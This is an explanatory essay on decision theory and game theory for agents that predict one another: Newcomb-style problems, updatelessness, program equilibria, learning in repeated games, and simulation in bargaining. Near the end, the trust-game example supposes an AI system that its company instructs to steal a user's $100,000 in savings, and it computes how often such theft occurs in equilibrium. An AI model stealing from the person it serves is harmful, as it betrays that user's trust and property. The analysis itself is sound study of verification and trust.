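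But her lack of trust in Carl plays no part in the proof. She proves that taking one box would get her nothing by tracing Carl's run. If distrust were the reason for her choice, we might expect her to have no view on what taking one box would lead to. Trusting him wouldn't help either. Suppose we add an axiom to her system stating that ZFC is sound. She can still trace his run, so if she found the box full, she would take both. Carl would then have proved something false, which is impossible if ZFC is sound. So the box must be empty, and she can get at most $1,000.

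Another objection is that the problem is unfair. Yudkowsky and Soares defend Newcomb's problem on the grounds that the predictor responds only to the choice he expects. That defence doesn't apply here, because Carl's response also depends on how Ruth reaches her choice. If she takes one box after ten steps of reasoning, Carl can follow her reasoning and fill the box. If she takes one box after a billion steps, he may fail to work out what she will do and leave it empty. In the extreme case, a "predictor" in the Prisoner's Dilemma is a single instruction to defect, with a comment claiming that it defects because it foresees that its opponent will. No theory should recommend cooperating with it.

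That program would defect against everyone, so neither Ruth's move nor her policy can influence it. Drescher's Carl is different because he would fill the box for an agent whose one-boxing he could prove. It may still be unfair that he can understand only some agents, but many real opponents have the same limitation. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a game in which a person and a program each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives that many dollars, and otherwise neither gets anything. The person has heard that the program is a very good predictor, so he writes 9. The program predicts this and writes 1. He wins $9 because the program can simulate him, even though he can't simulate it. The program gets only $1, even if calling the game unfair excuses its decision theory.

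### Choosing a policy before computing the forecast

Ruth could choose her policy before she works out what Carl predicted. Abram Demski developed this approach in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) using a logical inductor, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains the inductor as a market in which each statement is a stock and the stock's price acts as the statement's probability. A slow process proves more theorems each day, and the prices adjust. The market is a logical inductor if no reasonably fast trader who risks a limited amount can make unlimited profits.

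Suppose Ruth can run this market to stage *n* before she has to act. She stops at a much earlier stage, *f*(*n*), such as the logarithm of *n*, and chooses the policy *p* with the highest expected payoff *U* according to the prices at that stage:

*p*\* = argmax over *p* of E_*f*(*n*)[*U* | policy = *p*]

A policy here is a program that takes the prices at stage *n* and returns an action. Ruth first chooses a policy, then runs the market to stage *n* and takes the action the policy returns.

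Carl has time to reach some stage between *f*(*n*) and *n*, so he can reproduce Ruth's choice of policy but not all of her later thinking. At stage *f*(*n*), she doesn't yet know his forecast. Suppose she thinks the box is full with probability 0.9 if her policy is to take one box, and 0.1 if it is to take both. Taking one box then has an expected value of $900,000, and taking both has an expected value of $101,000, so she chooses the policy of taking one box. By stage *n* she knows what he predicted, but she still takes one box because she follows the policy she chose. Demski has the agent occasionally pick a policy at random so that it learns the results of different policies.

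Ruth's best policy depends on how Carl uses his forecast. If he fills the box whenever he thinks she is at least 95 per cent likely to take it alone, she can take both boxes just under 5 per cent of the time, which raises her average payoff by only about $50. If he puts in an amount proportional to that probability, she does best by always taking only that box.

Under this approach, Ruth postpones every calculation that takes longer than *f*(*n*). Choosing *f* is difficult because her probabilities are nearly worthless if she chooses her policy too early, and she already knows the forecast if she waits too long. Demski calls the method "just a dirty trick" and offers no principled way to choose the stage. A slower-growing *f* protects her from more predictors, but she then takes longer to arrive at sensible policies.

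In a comment on Demski's post, Richard Ngo suggested adding an even earlier stage that decides how to use the policy-choosing stage. Martín Soto replied that this adds protection but gives more power to a very early stage, when the agent knows little, so the trade-off remains. Stuart Armstrong asked whether the agent could look for such problems at the very beginning and decide what to do as soon as it detected one. Demski answered that the agent's initial beliefs would be too poor to recognise them.

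Some facts are also hard for an agent to set aside until it has chosen a policy. Demski imagines a creator who reads an agent's code and runs it only if it will plant flowers. The agent would rather not plant flowers, but it prefers planting them to never existing. Once it takes its own existence as given, it has no reason to plant them. To avoid this, it must choose its policy before using the fact that it exists, but its axioms or senses may make that fact available from the start.

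The method also fails in a problem that Demski calls Troll Bridge. The agent gets 10 for crossing a bridge and 5 for staying put, but if it crosses because it is trying out a policy at random, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0. If the agent could prove that crossing leads to 0, it would cross only at random, so crossing would lead to 0. By Löb's theorem, if a system proves that a statement would be true if it were provable, the system also proves the statement. The agent therefore concludes that crossing leads to 0 and stays put. Choosing the policy earlier doesn't solve this, because any *f* that keeps growing eventually gives the agent time to find the proof. Demski offered this as a sketch he had not checked in detail, and Paul Christiano doubted it in the comments.

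### Updateless choice about logical facts

Updateless choice means following the policy that looked best before the agent learned certain facts. A standard example is counterfactual mugging, which Soto describes in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*. A fair coin lands heads, and a man who can predict Ruth's choices asks her for $100. He would have given her $1,000 if the coin had landed tails, but only if he predicted that she would pay on heads. Once she knows it landed heads, paying gains her nothing. Before the toss, a policy of paying was worth $450 on average, so an updateless Ruth pays.

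Soto then replaces the coin with the question of whether the trillionth digit of pi is odd or even. The digit is fixed, but someone who hasn't calculated it can still be uncertain about it. Carl's forecast is the same kind of fact for Ruth, because she could calculate it. An updateless Ruth calculates the forecast, learns whether the box is full or empty, and still follows the policy that looked best before she knew.

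She therefore doesn't have to avoid learning the forecast. Yudkowsky made this point to Soto, writing that an updateless agent "should never need to remain ignorant of anything", since it can react to new information as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but said the agent still has to decide in advance which facts its future actions should depend on. Different starting beliefs lead to different decisions, and he sees no rule that works for all of them. Learning everything first and then deciding what to use doesn't help, because that decision would depend on everything the agent had learned.

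Being updateless about mathematics is also harder than being updateless about a coin. *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* explains that in simple models with coins, the agent knows all of logic from the start, so it can write down a complete policy for its later selves to follow. With mathematical facts, the later selves reason better than the one that chose the policy. The early self can't list a response to every theorem they might prove, so it has to hand control to a more powerful program that it doesn't understand.

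The required ignorance is difficult even to describe. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* tried a reasoner that hadn't been told any axioms of arithmetic, so that it might be uncertain about distant digits of pi. But a short program can generate all the digits, while a sequence that matches pi for a long time and then departs from it needs a more complicated description. The reasoner considers simple patterns more likely, so after seeing enough digits it predicts the later ones correctly.

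*Doubts about Updatelessness* questions whether there is a clear answer to what an agent would do if a digit of pi were different. Suppose two agents behave identically, but one calculates pi by an obvious method and the other by a disguised one. A predictor who imagines a different digit may change the result of the obvious calculation but overlook the disguised one. He would then predict different actions from the two agents and reward them differently. The essay concludes that these problems have more to do with controlling the predictor's calculation than with caring about mathematically impossible worlds.

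It also offers a rule for what to postpone. The agent should first use everything that would be the same in the situation the predictor imagines, and only then choose a policy. Suppose a predictor gives Ruth $2 if a bit is 1, provided she would pay $1 if it were 0. The bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so a policy of paying is worth $0.50 on average. Ruth can first look at a second bit that matches this one 75 per cent of the time. If the second bit is 1, the policy is worth $1.25, and if it is 0, the policy loses $0.25. By adopting the policy only when the second bit is 1, she raises her average to $0.625.

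This works only if the second bit stays the same when the predictor imagines the first one coming out differently. If it would change too, she should choose her policy before looking. In Drescher's problem, Ruth could therefore start with facts unrelated to what Carl expects of her, such as the value of the money in the transparent box. She should postpone using his forecast and anything that reveals it. To apply the rule, she has to know enough about how he predicts to tell which facts would reveal his forecast, without using that knowledge to work out what he predicted.

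Demski later became less hopeful about using updateless choice when several agents have to coordinate. *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* argues that updateless decision theory lacks the concepts needed for such problems, and connects this to the theory's difficulties with logical uncertainty. If both sides try to fix their policies before learning about each other, they may race to commit before either has thought it through.

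### Training a predictor that learns

If Ruth meets Carl repeatedly and he bases his forecasts on her past choices, she can causally influence him. Suppose he fills the box whenever she took one box last time. Taking both today gains her $1,000 but costs her $1,000,000 in the next round, so she should take one box as long as she values a dollar in the next round at more than a tenth of a cent now. Simulating him helps her here because she can see how her choice today will affect his next forecast.

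She could also learn which calculations to postpone. Suppose Carl runs her program for up to a thousand steps before each round and leaves the box empty if she hasn't reached a decision by then. Over many rounds, Ruth may find that the box is full when she quickly settles on taking it alone, and empty when she simulates Carl before deciding. She can then postpone the simulation until after she has decided. To learn this, she needs enough similar rounds to discover the pattern, and she has to care enough about later rounds to accept the losses from early mistakes, but she doesn't need a theory of impossible arithmetic.

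This doesn't work with every predictor. If Carl studies only the program Ruth started with and ignores what she has done since, her choices can't train him. If he reads her current policy, the result depends on how she learns. If she compares acts while holding her policy fixed, she can't settle on one box, by a theorem that Bell and colleagues proved.

In the final round, Ruth's choice can't affect any later forecast. If both of them know which round is the last, Carl can expect her to take both boxes then. His forecast for that round no longer depends on what she does in the round before, so she has no reason to take one box there either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. If they meet only once, this difficulty arises immediately. Ruth might prepare by practising on smaller imagined versions of the problem, where she could learn that she does better by deciding early.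 But this would help only if she learned it while Carl could still follow her reasoning, before she simulated him.

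## Whether two planners can fully model each other

Line 1 of the argument requires an accurate model of how the other party plans. In Drescher's problem, Ruth has such a model because she can compute far more than Carl. If two planners have equal computing power and each is trying to model the other, it isn't obvious that either can succeed.

The difficulty is greatest in matching pennies. Ruth and Carl each turn a coin to heads or tails without seeing the other's coin. Ruth wins $1 from Carl if the coins match, and he wins $1 from her if they differ. Each gains by predicting the other and loses by being predictable. In the only Nash equilibrium, each player chooses heads or tails with equal probability.

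### Someone who sets out to defy prediction

Scriven (1965) argued in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* that nobody, however much they know, can predict a person determined to prove them wrong. His proof applies to the coins as follows.

1. Carl knows all the information Ruth is using, and he can work out whatever follows from it before he has to move.
2. Suppose the information implies that he will play heads. He works this out too and plays tails, so the information implied something false.
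3. Her information therefore implies either a false prediction or none.

Ruth can't solve the problem by keeping her forecast secret, because Carl can calculate it himself. If she expects his defiance and reverses the forecast, he can repeat the reversal. He could also toss his coin, but that would fool her only half the time. Scriven accepts that something causes Carl's choice and that people could explain it afterwards. A bystander might predict it, provided Carl isn't trying to defy the bystander as well.

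Lewis and Richardson (1966), in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, point out that this proof assumes both Ruth and Carl can finish their calculations. If Ruth doesn't finish, her failure to predict Carl shows nothing about him, and if Carl doesn't finish, he can't be sure of defying her. But the amount each has to calculate depends on how much the other does. Suppose each needs one more step than the other takes. Ruth can predict a Carl who has 1,000 steps if she has 1,001, but he can defy her if he has 1,002. Whatever number of steps one of them has, the other could have enough to succeed, but no pair of numbers lets both finish.

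Scriven assumed that two planners could both finish modeling each other. Lewis and Richardson see no reason to believe this, and they treat his strange conclusion as grounds for rejecting the assumption. Suppose Ruth is trying to predict what Carl will do, and Carl is trying to prove her wrong. If only Ruth finishes her calculation, she predicts Carl correctly. If only Carl finishes, she has to guess. Letting Carl calculate for as long as he likes doesn't save Scriven's proof, because an equally patient Ruth would do the same and neither would ever act.

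### Programs that run each other

Two programs can get stuck like this even when neither is written to defy the other. Suppose Ruth and Carl each submit a program to play the Prisoner's Dilemma, and each program can read the other's code. Ruth's program begins by running Carl's to predict its move. Carl's begins by running Ruth's, which runs Carl's again, and so on, so neither program ever chooses a move. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) compares this to a scene in *The Princess Bride*, where a man tries to work out which cup holds poison from what the poisoner expects him to think.

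The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz avoided the problem in 2004 with a program that cooperates if its opponent is an exact copy of it and otherwise defects. This program only compares its own text with its opponent's, so it always finishes, but it defects against a program that differs by a single character. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposed a program that doesn't require an exact copy. With a small probability *ε* it cooperates straight away. Otherwise it simulates the opponent's program playing against it and makes the same move the opponent makes.

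Suppose both players submit this program with *ε* = 0.05. Each program in the chain has a 5% chance of stopping without running another, so the chain contains 20 programs on average, and fewer than 1% of chains contain more than 100. The last program cooperates, the one that ran it copies that move, and so on back to the start, so both players always cooperate.

If Ruth's program cooperates with probability *q*, Carl's cooperates with probability *ε* + (1 − *ε*)*q*. With the usual payoffs and *ε* = 0.05, Ruth earns 3 by always cooperating and 1.20 by always defecting. Full cooperation is her best choice as long as *ε* is below one third. Oesterheld compares Carl's program to tit-for-tat, with simulations taking the place of earlier rounds. Ruth's choice of program therefore influences what Carl's program does, even though neither program has access to the other's actual move.

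*A failed solution to open-source game theory* notes that these simulation-based programs may take a long time to run. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) shows that programs of this general kind can support many more outcomes, but that without a shared source of random numbers they can't support everything that Tennenholtz's approach can. A program could instead cooperate when it proves that its opponent will, but Cooper and colleagues warn that proving anything about a large neural network may be impossible.

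A random stopping rule also doesn't make a defiant opponent predictable. In matching pennies, let both programs play heads straight away with probability 0.05. Otherwise, Ruth's program runs Carl's and plays the same side, while Carl's runs Ruth's and plays the opposite. Write *r* and *c* for their probabilities of playing heads:

*r* = 0.05 + 0.95*c*

*c* = 0.05 + 0.95(1 − *r*)

The solution is *r* ≈ 0.526 and *c* ≈ 0.501, and the coins match almost exactly half the time. Ruth has run a perfect copy of Carl's program, but the copy drew its own random numbers, so its move gives her no information about his actual move. She has the model that line 1 requires, but she can't derive the definite forecast in line 2 from it.

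### Learning to predict a rational opponent

People usually have to learn about an opponent by watching what he does. Suppose Ruth and Carl play matching pennies every day. Each starts with a probability for every policy the other might be following, revises these probabilities by Bayes' rule, and plays a best response. To predict well, they only have to get the probabilities right, so 50:50 is the correct forecast for someone who tosses a coin.

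Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, proved that learning to predict and responding optimally can conflict. Each player has a set of policies that the other considers possible. These sets must be neutral, meaning that they don't depend on the payoffs, the same criteria apply to both players, and having more moves available never shrinks a player's set. A set that contains a policy must also contain trivial variants of it, such as the same policy with heads and tails swapped. For each policy that randomises, the set must also contain a deterministic policy that makes only moves the random one might make.

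Ideally, each player could learn any policy in the other's set and find a best response within their own. Nachbar's theorem shows that in repeated matching pennies, no beliefs give both players both abilities, however patient they are. The same holds in many other repeated games where neither player has a move that is always at least as good as the alternatives, though in some of these games it holds only if the players are impatient enough.

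To see why, take any definite policy in Ruth's set. By neutrality, Carl's set contains a policy that mismatches it every day. If Ruth could learn to predict Carl's policy, she would change her play and stop losing, so her original policy wouldn't be a best response. Her original policy can be a best response only if she was so sure Carl wouldn't play the mismatching policy that she could never learn he was playing it.

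Nachbar gives an example with three policies for each player: always heads, always tails, and a fair coin toss every day. Suppose Ruth plays tails on the first day and Carl plays heads. She now knows he isn't an "always tails" player, so she plays heads from then on to match him. He knows she isn't an "always heads" player, so he also plays heads from then on, expecting to mismatch her. Ruth therefore wins every day after the first.

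Carl can't learn from this because Ruth's actual policy, which depends on his first move, was never on his list. Ruth has played both sides, so the only policy left on the list is the coin toss. He sees an endless run of heads as luck, and he keeps playing heads because he thinks nothing he does will improve his chances.

Adding more complicated policies doesn't solve the problem, because the best responses become more complicated too. Allowing every possible policy doesn't work either, because for any forecasting method, some policy always does whatever the method rates as less likely, much as Scriven's chooser does. Nachbar says only that nobody can rule out a failure to learn. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2003) generalises the theorem. In reply, *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* (Norman, 2022) argues that players need to be able to learn only optimal play,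 not every policy in a set. With this weaker requirement, rational learning is possible in many of the games Nachbar considered, including games where the players want to coordinate.

*On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) reached a stronger negative result without restricting what players believe or how they learn. In its version of matching pennies, the loser buys the winner a treat. Ruth gets an ice cream cone if both coins show heads and a milkshake if both show tails, and Carl's prizes also depend on which sides show. Neither knows how much the other likes each treat.

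If both predicted well, at least one of them would have to randomise. Otherwise Carl would foresee Ruth's move and mismatch it, and Ruth would foresee his and match it, but they can't both succeed. Yet a strictly rational player randomises only when both moves are worth exactly the same. Suppose Ruth values the cone at 3 and the milkshake at 2, and doesn't mind what she buys for Carl. She is indifferent only if she thinks he will play heads with probability 0.4. At 0.401, heads is worth 1.203 to her and tails 1.198, so she always plays heads. Her tastes could be any numbers within a range, while a given history of play leads her to just one forecast, so the chance that any of her forecasts makes her exactly indifferent is zero.

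This argument covers players who care only about today. Foster and Young extend it to players who look ahead, in two-player games where one player's gain is the other's loss and every equilibrium gives every move a positive probability. They assume small random amounts, drawn once from a continuous range, alter the payoffs before play begins. Each player knows how the amounts were drawn but not the other player's amounts, chooses with perfect rationality, and learns only from observed moves. Then, with probability one, at least one player never learns to predict the other, and play doesn't settle close to a Nash equilibrium.

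The result depends heavily on perfect rationality. At a forecast of 0.401, Ruth would lose only 0.005 by playing tails, so a player willing to accept slightly less than the best payoff could randomise. Foster and Young also note that the players' average behaviour may look like an equilibrium to an outsider, even though the players can't predict each other.

### A grain of truth

The economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer had given a more hopeful answer in 1993. They studied players who repeat a known game, see each other's moves, and respond optimally to their beliefs. If each player initially gives the other's actual policy some probability, however small, both learn to predict the course of play, which comes to resemble a Nash equilibrium. Kalai and Lehrer called this initial probability a "grain of truth". *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* cites a bound on total prediction error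 that grows with the logarithm of one over this probability, so reducing it from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the bound.

A simple set of policies can meet the condition. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, each policy in one such set cooperates until a fixed date, which may never come, or until either player defects, and then defects forever. If Ruth expects Carl to defect on day 10, she may do best to follow the policy in the set that defects from day 9. Whatever she believes about which of these policies he follows, one of them is a best response. But the set leaves out tit-for-tat and most other policies.

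*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains that extending a planner's list of policies may not help. Suppose Ruth's best policy isn't on Carl's list, so he adds it. This changes his beliefs and perhaps his best policy, which may no longer be on her list. If she adds that, her best policy may change again. They need a list that already includes the best responses to beliefs about the list itself.

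Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein built a large set of this kind in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), using an imaginary device called a reflective oracle. The oracle answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the oracle. For example, a program could ask whether another program will play heads with probability above one half. The oracle answers yes if the probability is higher and no if it is lower, and may answer at random if it is exactly one half.

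Suppose Carl's program queries the oracle about whether the program is more likely to play heads than tails, then plays tails if the answer is yes and heads if it is no. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always play tails, making the answer wrong. Always answering no would also be wrong. The oracle therefore answers yes half the time, so the program plays heads half the time and the answers are consistent. Scriven thought his defiant chooser could also defeat a forecast of percentages, for example by playing heads 30 per cent of the time after a forecast of 70. That reversal changes nothing when the forecast is 50 per cent. Carl could choose some other percentage if he knew the exact forecast, but the oracle's random answers prevent his program from determining it.

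Wyeth and colleagues consider the set of all policies that a program with access to the oracle can carry out. This set includes all computable policies and the best responses to beliefs about the set, so players who use it have a grain of truth. In matching pennies, these players eventually play close to 50:50 if they care almost entirely about the present round.

The theorems of Nachbar and of Foster and Young don't rule this out, because the set breaks their assumptions. Nachbar's theorem requires every randomising policy in the set to have a deterministic counterpart there, and at least one has none. Foster and Young's argument requires payoffs that can vary by arbitrary real numbers, which this set doesn't allow. The oracle can also handle programs that never finish in more than one way, and this can give two moves exactly the same value.

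No real machine can have a perfect oracle. A program can approximate some reflective oracles ever more closely, but it may never know how close it has come. The players must also share an oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify for people, though they suggest that members of a common culture might come close to meeting it. The result shows that complete mutual modelling is logically consistent, but not how two strangers could achieve it.

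Accurate mutual prediction doesn't guarantee cooperation either. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that learners of this kind may end up always defecting in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, since that is also a Nash equilibrium. Discussing Kalai and Lehrer, Nachbar notes that players can predict what will happen and still be wrong about what would happen if they acted differently. Bonanno's player was in this position when she faced the computer that copied her. So with a grain of truth, she can arrive at the forecast in line 2 without knowing whether line 3 is true.

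### Agents that predict themselves

In all these models of learning, Ruth treats her own policy as outside the world she is trying to predict. Alexander Meulemans and colleagues call this decoupled agency. With decoupled beliefs, her move gives her no evidence about a move Carl makes at the same time. Their paper, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, instead models agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. Each hypothesis describes a whole universe, including the agent. With these coupled beliefs, an agent's own choice can be evidence about what a similar agent will choose.

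Suppose Ruth thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that Carl is running the same program in the same situation, and a 20 per cent chance that he is unrelated to her and equally likely to cooperate or defect. Suppose also that her choice doesn't alter these percentages. If she cooperates, Carl cooperates with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. If she defects, he cooperates with probability 0.1.

| | Carl cooperates if Ruth cooperates | Carl cooperates if Ruth defects | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
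|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coupled beliefs | 0.9 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| Decoupled beliefs | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 |

In both rows, she thinks Carl has an even chance of cooperating overall, but she cooperates only when her beliefs about their moves are coupled. Her move doesn't cause his in either row, so she is reasoning as an evidential decision theorist. A causal decision theorist could accept the probabilities in the first row and still defect.

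Meulemans and colleagues argue that there are reasons to expect coupling apart from its role in producing cooperation. AI systems may come from the same base model, and separate agents may arrive at similar solutions to the same task. A universe containing two similar agents also takes less information to describe than one containing two different agents, because part of the description covers both. An agent that considers simpler universes more likely will therefore expect some similarity from the start. Meulemans and colleagues prove that such agents can predict each other consistently, using a construction they developed in place of a reflective oracle.

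If these agents have a grain of truth, they converge to what Meulemans and colleagues call a subjective embedded equilibrium. Each agent then approximately best responds to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the others are. Those beliefs might still be wrong about moves that nobody makes. The agents converge to an equilibrium based on their true similarities only under further conditions.

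### Forecasting a choice while making it

Ruth needs a forecast of herself even if her beliefs are decoupled, because a full model of Carl includes what he expects her to do. Some philosophers deny that she can have one while she is still deciding. *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger 2023) lists the main contributions to this dispute. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi argued against assigning probabilities to one's own acts during deliberation, and James Joyce, Wlodek Rabinowicz and Alan Hájek later defended the practice.

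One argument against assigning probabilities to one's own actions is that bets, a common way to measure a person's probabilities, measure these poorly. Suppose a friend offers Ruth $10 if she plays heads, but she must pay $10 if she plays tails. She can guarantee a win by playing heads, so whether she accepts shows how much she minds playing heads and reveals little about how likely she thought she was to play it. A defender can answer that Ruth still had a probability before the bet, and that the bet changed the choice it was supposed to measure, just as a hot thermometer warms a small cup of water.

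Huttegger assumes that people can assign these probabilities to their own acts, and in the theories he discusses, deliberation can't start without them. In those theories, Ruth's estimate of what she will do is evidence about the world, so it changes how good each option looks, which in turn changes her estimate.

One might also worry that if Ruth were certain of what she would do, she would have nothing left to decide. Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, answers that predicting and deciding address different questions. An agent uses evidence to predict whether she will do something, and weighs reasons for and against it to decide whether to do it. For example, a woman might trust a close friend's confident prediction that she will adopt a child before she sees why she should. She would still have to decide whether to adopt, and her confidence in the prediction wouldn't prevent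 her from deciding.

Hieronymi also separates outcomes that are certain from outcomes that are "impervious" to what a person decides. A genetic condition may carry a 30 per cent risk of a fatal illness that no decision can alter, so the outcome is uncertain but impervious. The adoption, by contrast, is certain but depends on a decision. It makes sense to plan around an outcome as a fixed fact only if it is impervious. The no-influence conclusion comes from confusing these two properties, by taking a confident forecast of Carl's move to show that the move doesn't depend on Ruth.

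Ruth can make the same mistake about herself. In Chicken, suppose she predicts from her model of Carl that he will go straight because he expects her to swerve. If she treats her own swerving as fixed, she overlooks that his plan depends on a choice she still has to make. But noticing this won't help her if Carl has already committed to going straight and stopped watching.

Sometimes Ruth should plan around a forecast of herself anyway. Hieronymi discusses Professor Procrastinate, who knows he would never finish a review he ought to write, so he does better to decline the invitation than to rely on his resolve. Similarly, if Ruth knows that she always loses her nerve at the last moment, she can't count on going straight and may do better to take another road.

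## Bargaining with an opponent whose demand is known

Suppose Carl can model Ruth well enough to know in advance what she will do. This ability can weaken his position in a negotiation if she knows about it, because she can work out how he would respond to each of her possible moves and choose the move that gets the response she likes best. This makes her the leader and him the follower, even if they never communicate.

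### The paradox of omniscience

In Chicken, if Carl always foresees Ruth's move, he gets 2 and she gets 4. Without that foresight, he could hope for more, because Ruth would have to allow for the chance that he goes straight.

Brams looked for this paradox of omniscience in the 78 different games in which two players have two moves each and rank the four outcomes without ties. He found it in six, including Chicken. In these games, the predicted player gets her best outcome because the other player foresees her choice and she knows that he does, while the predictor gets something worse than his best. In two more games, the predicted player gets only her second-best outcome but still does better than the predictor. Both players would prefer another outcome in those two games, but they can't reach it.

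Carl's foresight hurts him only if Ruth knows about it. If he could foresee her move without her suspecting it, she would choose as she would against anyone else, and his foresight would only help him avoid mistakes.

Brams's solution is to let the players keep moving after their first choices. Suppose Ruth has gone straight and Carl has swerved, so her payoff is 4 and his is 2.

1. Carl can switch to going straight. Both drivers are then heading for a crash, which is worth 1 to each.
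2. Ruth now does better by swerving, which gives her 2 and Carl 4. Carl has his best outcome, so he stops there.
3. Ruth can foresee all this, so she swerves before he switches, and both get 3.
4. Neither driver then leaves mutual swerving, because going straight would start the same sequence and end with a payoff of 2.

This works only if the players can enter the worst outcome and leave it again. Two governments may be able to approach a war and then back away, but two cars can't back out of a collision. Further moves may also provide no resolution in some games, which *Superior Beings* (Brams, 2007) discusses in a section on a second paradox.

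Jordan (2023), in *Game theory and omniscience*, argues against Brams that the paradox has no resolution in normal games, where each player chooses once. The two positions can be reconciled, because Brams resolves the paradox by changing the game to give Carl a later move that Ruth has to worry about. If Carl has only one move and will always make the best response to hers, Jordan is right that he can get only 2.

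### Being unable to receive a message

Carl would be safer in Chicken if he were blindfolded and Ruth knew it. She would then gain nothing by throwing her steering wheel out of the window, because he couldn't react to it. More generally, a negotiator can gain from being unable to receive a message, as the economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (first published in 1960, cited here as Schelling 1980). For example, if a union plans to announce a final demand on Friday, an employer who is known to be out of reach until Monday may never have to answer it.

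Someone who has already made a demand can benefit from the same inability. If Ruth names her price and then turns off her phone, Carl can't tell her that he has made a final offer of his own. In both cases the other side has to know about the inability. If Ruth doesn't realise that Carl is wearing a blindfold, she may throw out her steering wheel anyway, and they will crash.

A blindfold protects Carl without requiring any resolve. He could try to get the same protection by hearing the demand and ignoring it, but once Ruth has fixed her demand, giving in is his best response, and she may expect him to see that.

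### Paying to simulate the other player

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) analyses when the ability to predict an opponent helps. In its model, two players choose simultaneously, but one of them, the simulator, has the option of giving up *c* units of payoff to find out exactly what the other is about to do and make the best response. The other player knows that this option exists but not whether the simulator has used it.

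One of their examples, the commitment game, has the payoffs below, with Ruth's first. Carl is the simulator.

| | Carl plays up | Carl plays down |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth plays left | 3, 0 | 1, 2 |
| Ruth plays right | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, Ruth plays left because it earns her 1 more than playing right, whatever Carl does. Carl therefore plays down and gets 2, while Ruth gets 1.

If Carl always simulates, he plays down after left and up after right. Ruth gets 1 from left and 2 from right, so she plays right, and Carl's payoff falls from 2 to 1. Playing right lowers her payoff by 1 against any fixed reply, but it also moves Carl from down to up, which raises her payoff by 2.

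Carl may still suffer this loss even if he can choose whether to simulate. When simulation is free, the original outcome remains an equilibrium, since he has nothing to learn about a Ruth who is sure to play left. But if there is any chance that she will play right, simulating is better for him than always playing down, and if she expects him to simulate, she should play right. If someone paid him even a small amount to simulate, the original equilibrium would disappear.

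A small penalty for simulating Ruth doesn't restore Carl's position. If simulating her lowers his payoff by 0.1, there is an equilibrium in which Ruth plays right 95 per cent of the time, and Carl simulates her half the time and otherwise plays up. She still averages 2, and he averages 0.95. He would be better off if he could show her that he had no means of simulating her.

In the trust game, the same ability helps both sides. Alice is considering letting an AI system from a company called Bobble manage her $100,000 in savings. If the system cooperates, it earns $50,000, which Alice and Bobble split equally. But Bobble may have instructed it to take all $150,000, including her savings. If Alice can't check its instructions, Bobble does better by stealing whenever she trusts it, so she declines and neither earns anything.

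Suppose Bobble shares some of the system's code, and Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to find out what the system will do. If Bobble were always honest, Alice would trust it without paying the programmer, which would tempt Bobble to steal. In the equilibrium that Kovařík and colleagues calculate, each side therefore keeps the other indifferent.

- Bobble steals with probability 7/100. Blind trust then costs Alice an average of $7,000 in stolen savings, exactly the price of checking.
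- Alice checks with probability 5/6 and trusts blindly with probability 1/6. Stealing earns Bobble $150,000 one time in six, which averages $25,000, the same as it gets from being honest.

The same equations give the results at other prices.

| Cost of checking | Chance that Bobble steals | Chance that Alice checks | Alice's average gain | Bobble's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1% | 5/6 | $23,750 | $25,000 |
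| $7,000 | 7% | 5/6 | $16,250 | $25,000 |
| $15,000 | 15% | 5/6 | $6,250 | $25,000 |

When checking gets cheaper, Bobble steals less often, but Alice checks at the same rate because her rate depends on what tempts Bobble. Her gain falls to zero when checking costs $20,000, and above that price this equilibrium no longer exists. Even at $7,000, there is another equilibrium in which they don't do business. If Bobble would steal at least 72 per cent of the time, checking isn't worth the money, so Alice walks away and Bobble has no reason to become more honest.

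The two games differ in how the simulator would fare if the other player could openly commit to a move. Bobble would commit to honesty, which would benefit both players, whereas Ruth would commit to right, which would hurt Carl. Kovařík and colleagues prove that if the outcome of such a commitment is better for both players than every equilibrium of the original game, then simulation creates an equilibrium that is also better for both, provided that simulating lowers the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount. They assume that whenever several responses are equally good for the simulator, the other player is indifferent between them too. Simulation helps in these games because the only obstacle to a deal was that one side couldn't show it was trustworthy.

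Outside this class, the effects of simulation vary. In games where one player's gain is the other's loss, such as matching pennies, only the simulator can benefit. Simulation can also hurt both players. Kovařík and colleagues describe two people who could start a business worth 100 to each of them. One partner would protect the profits with a four-letter password. The other won't try to steal the money, because there are 456,976 possible passwords and a wrong guess means jail. But if he can easily simulate her choice of password, he will steal it. She expects this and refuses to start the business, so neither gets the 100.

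If Carl always simulates Ruth in Chicken, the equilibrium in which he goes straight and gets 4 disappears. He loses nothing, though, if she would have gone straight anyway.

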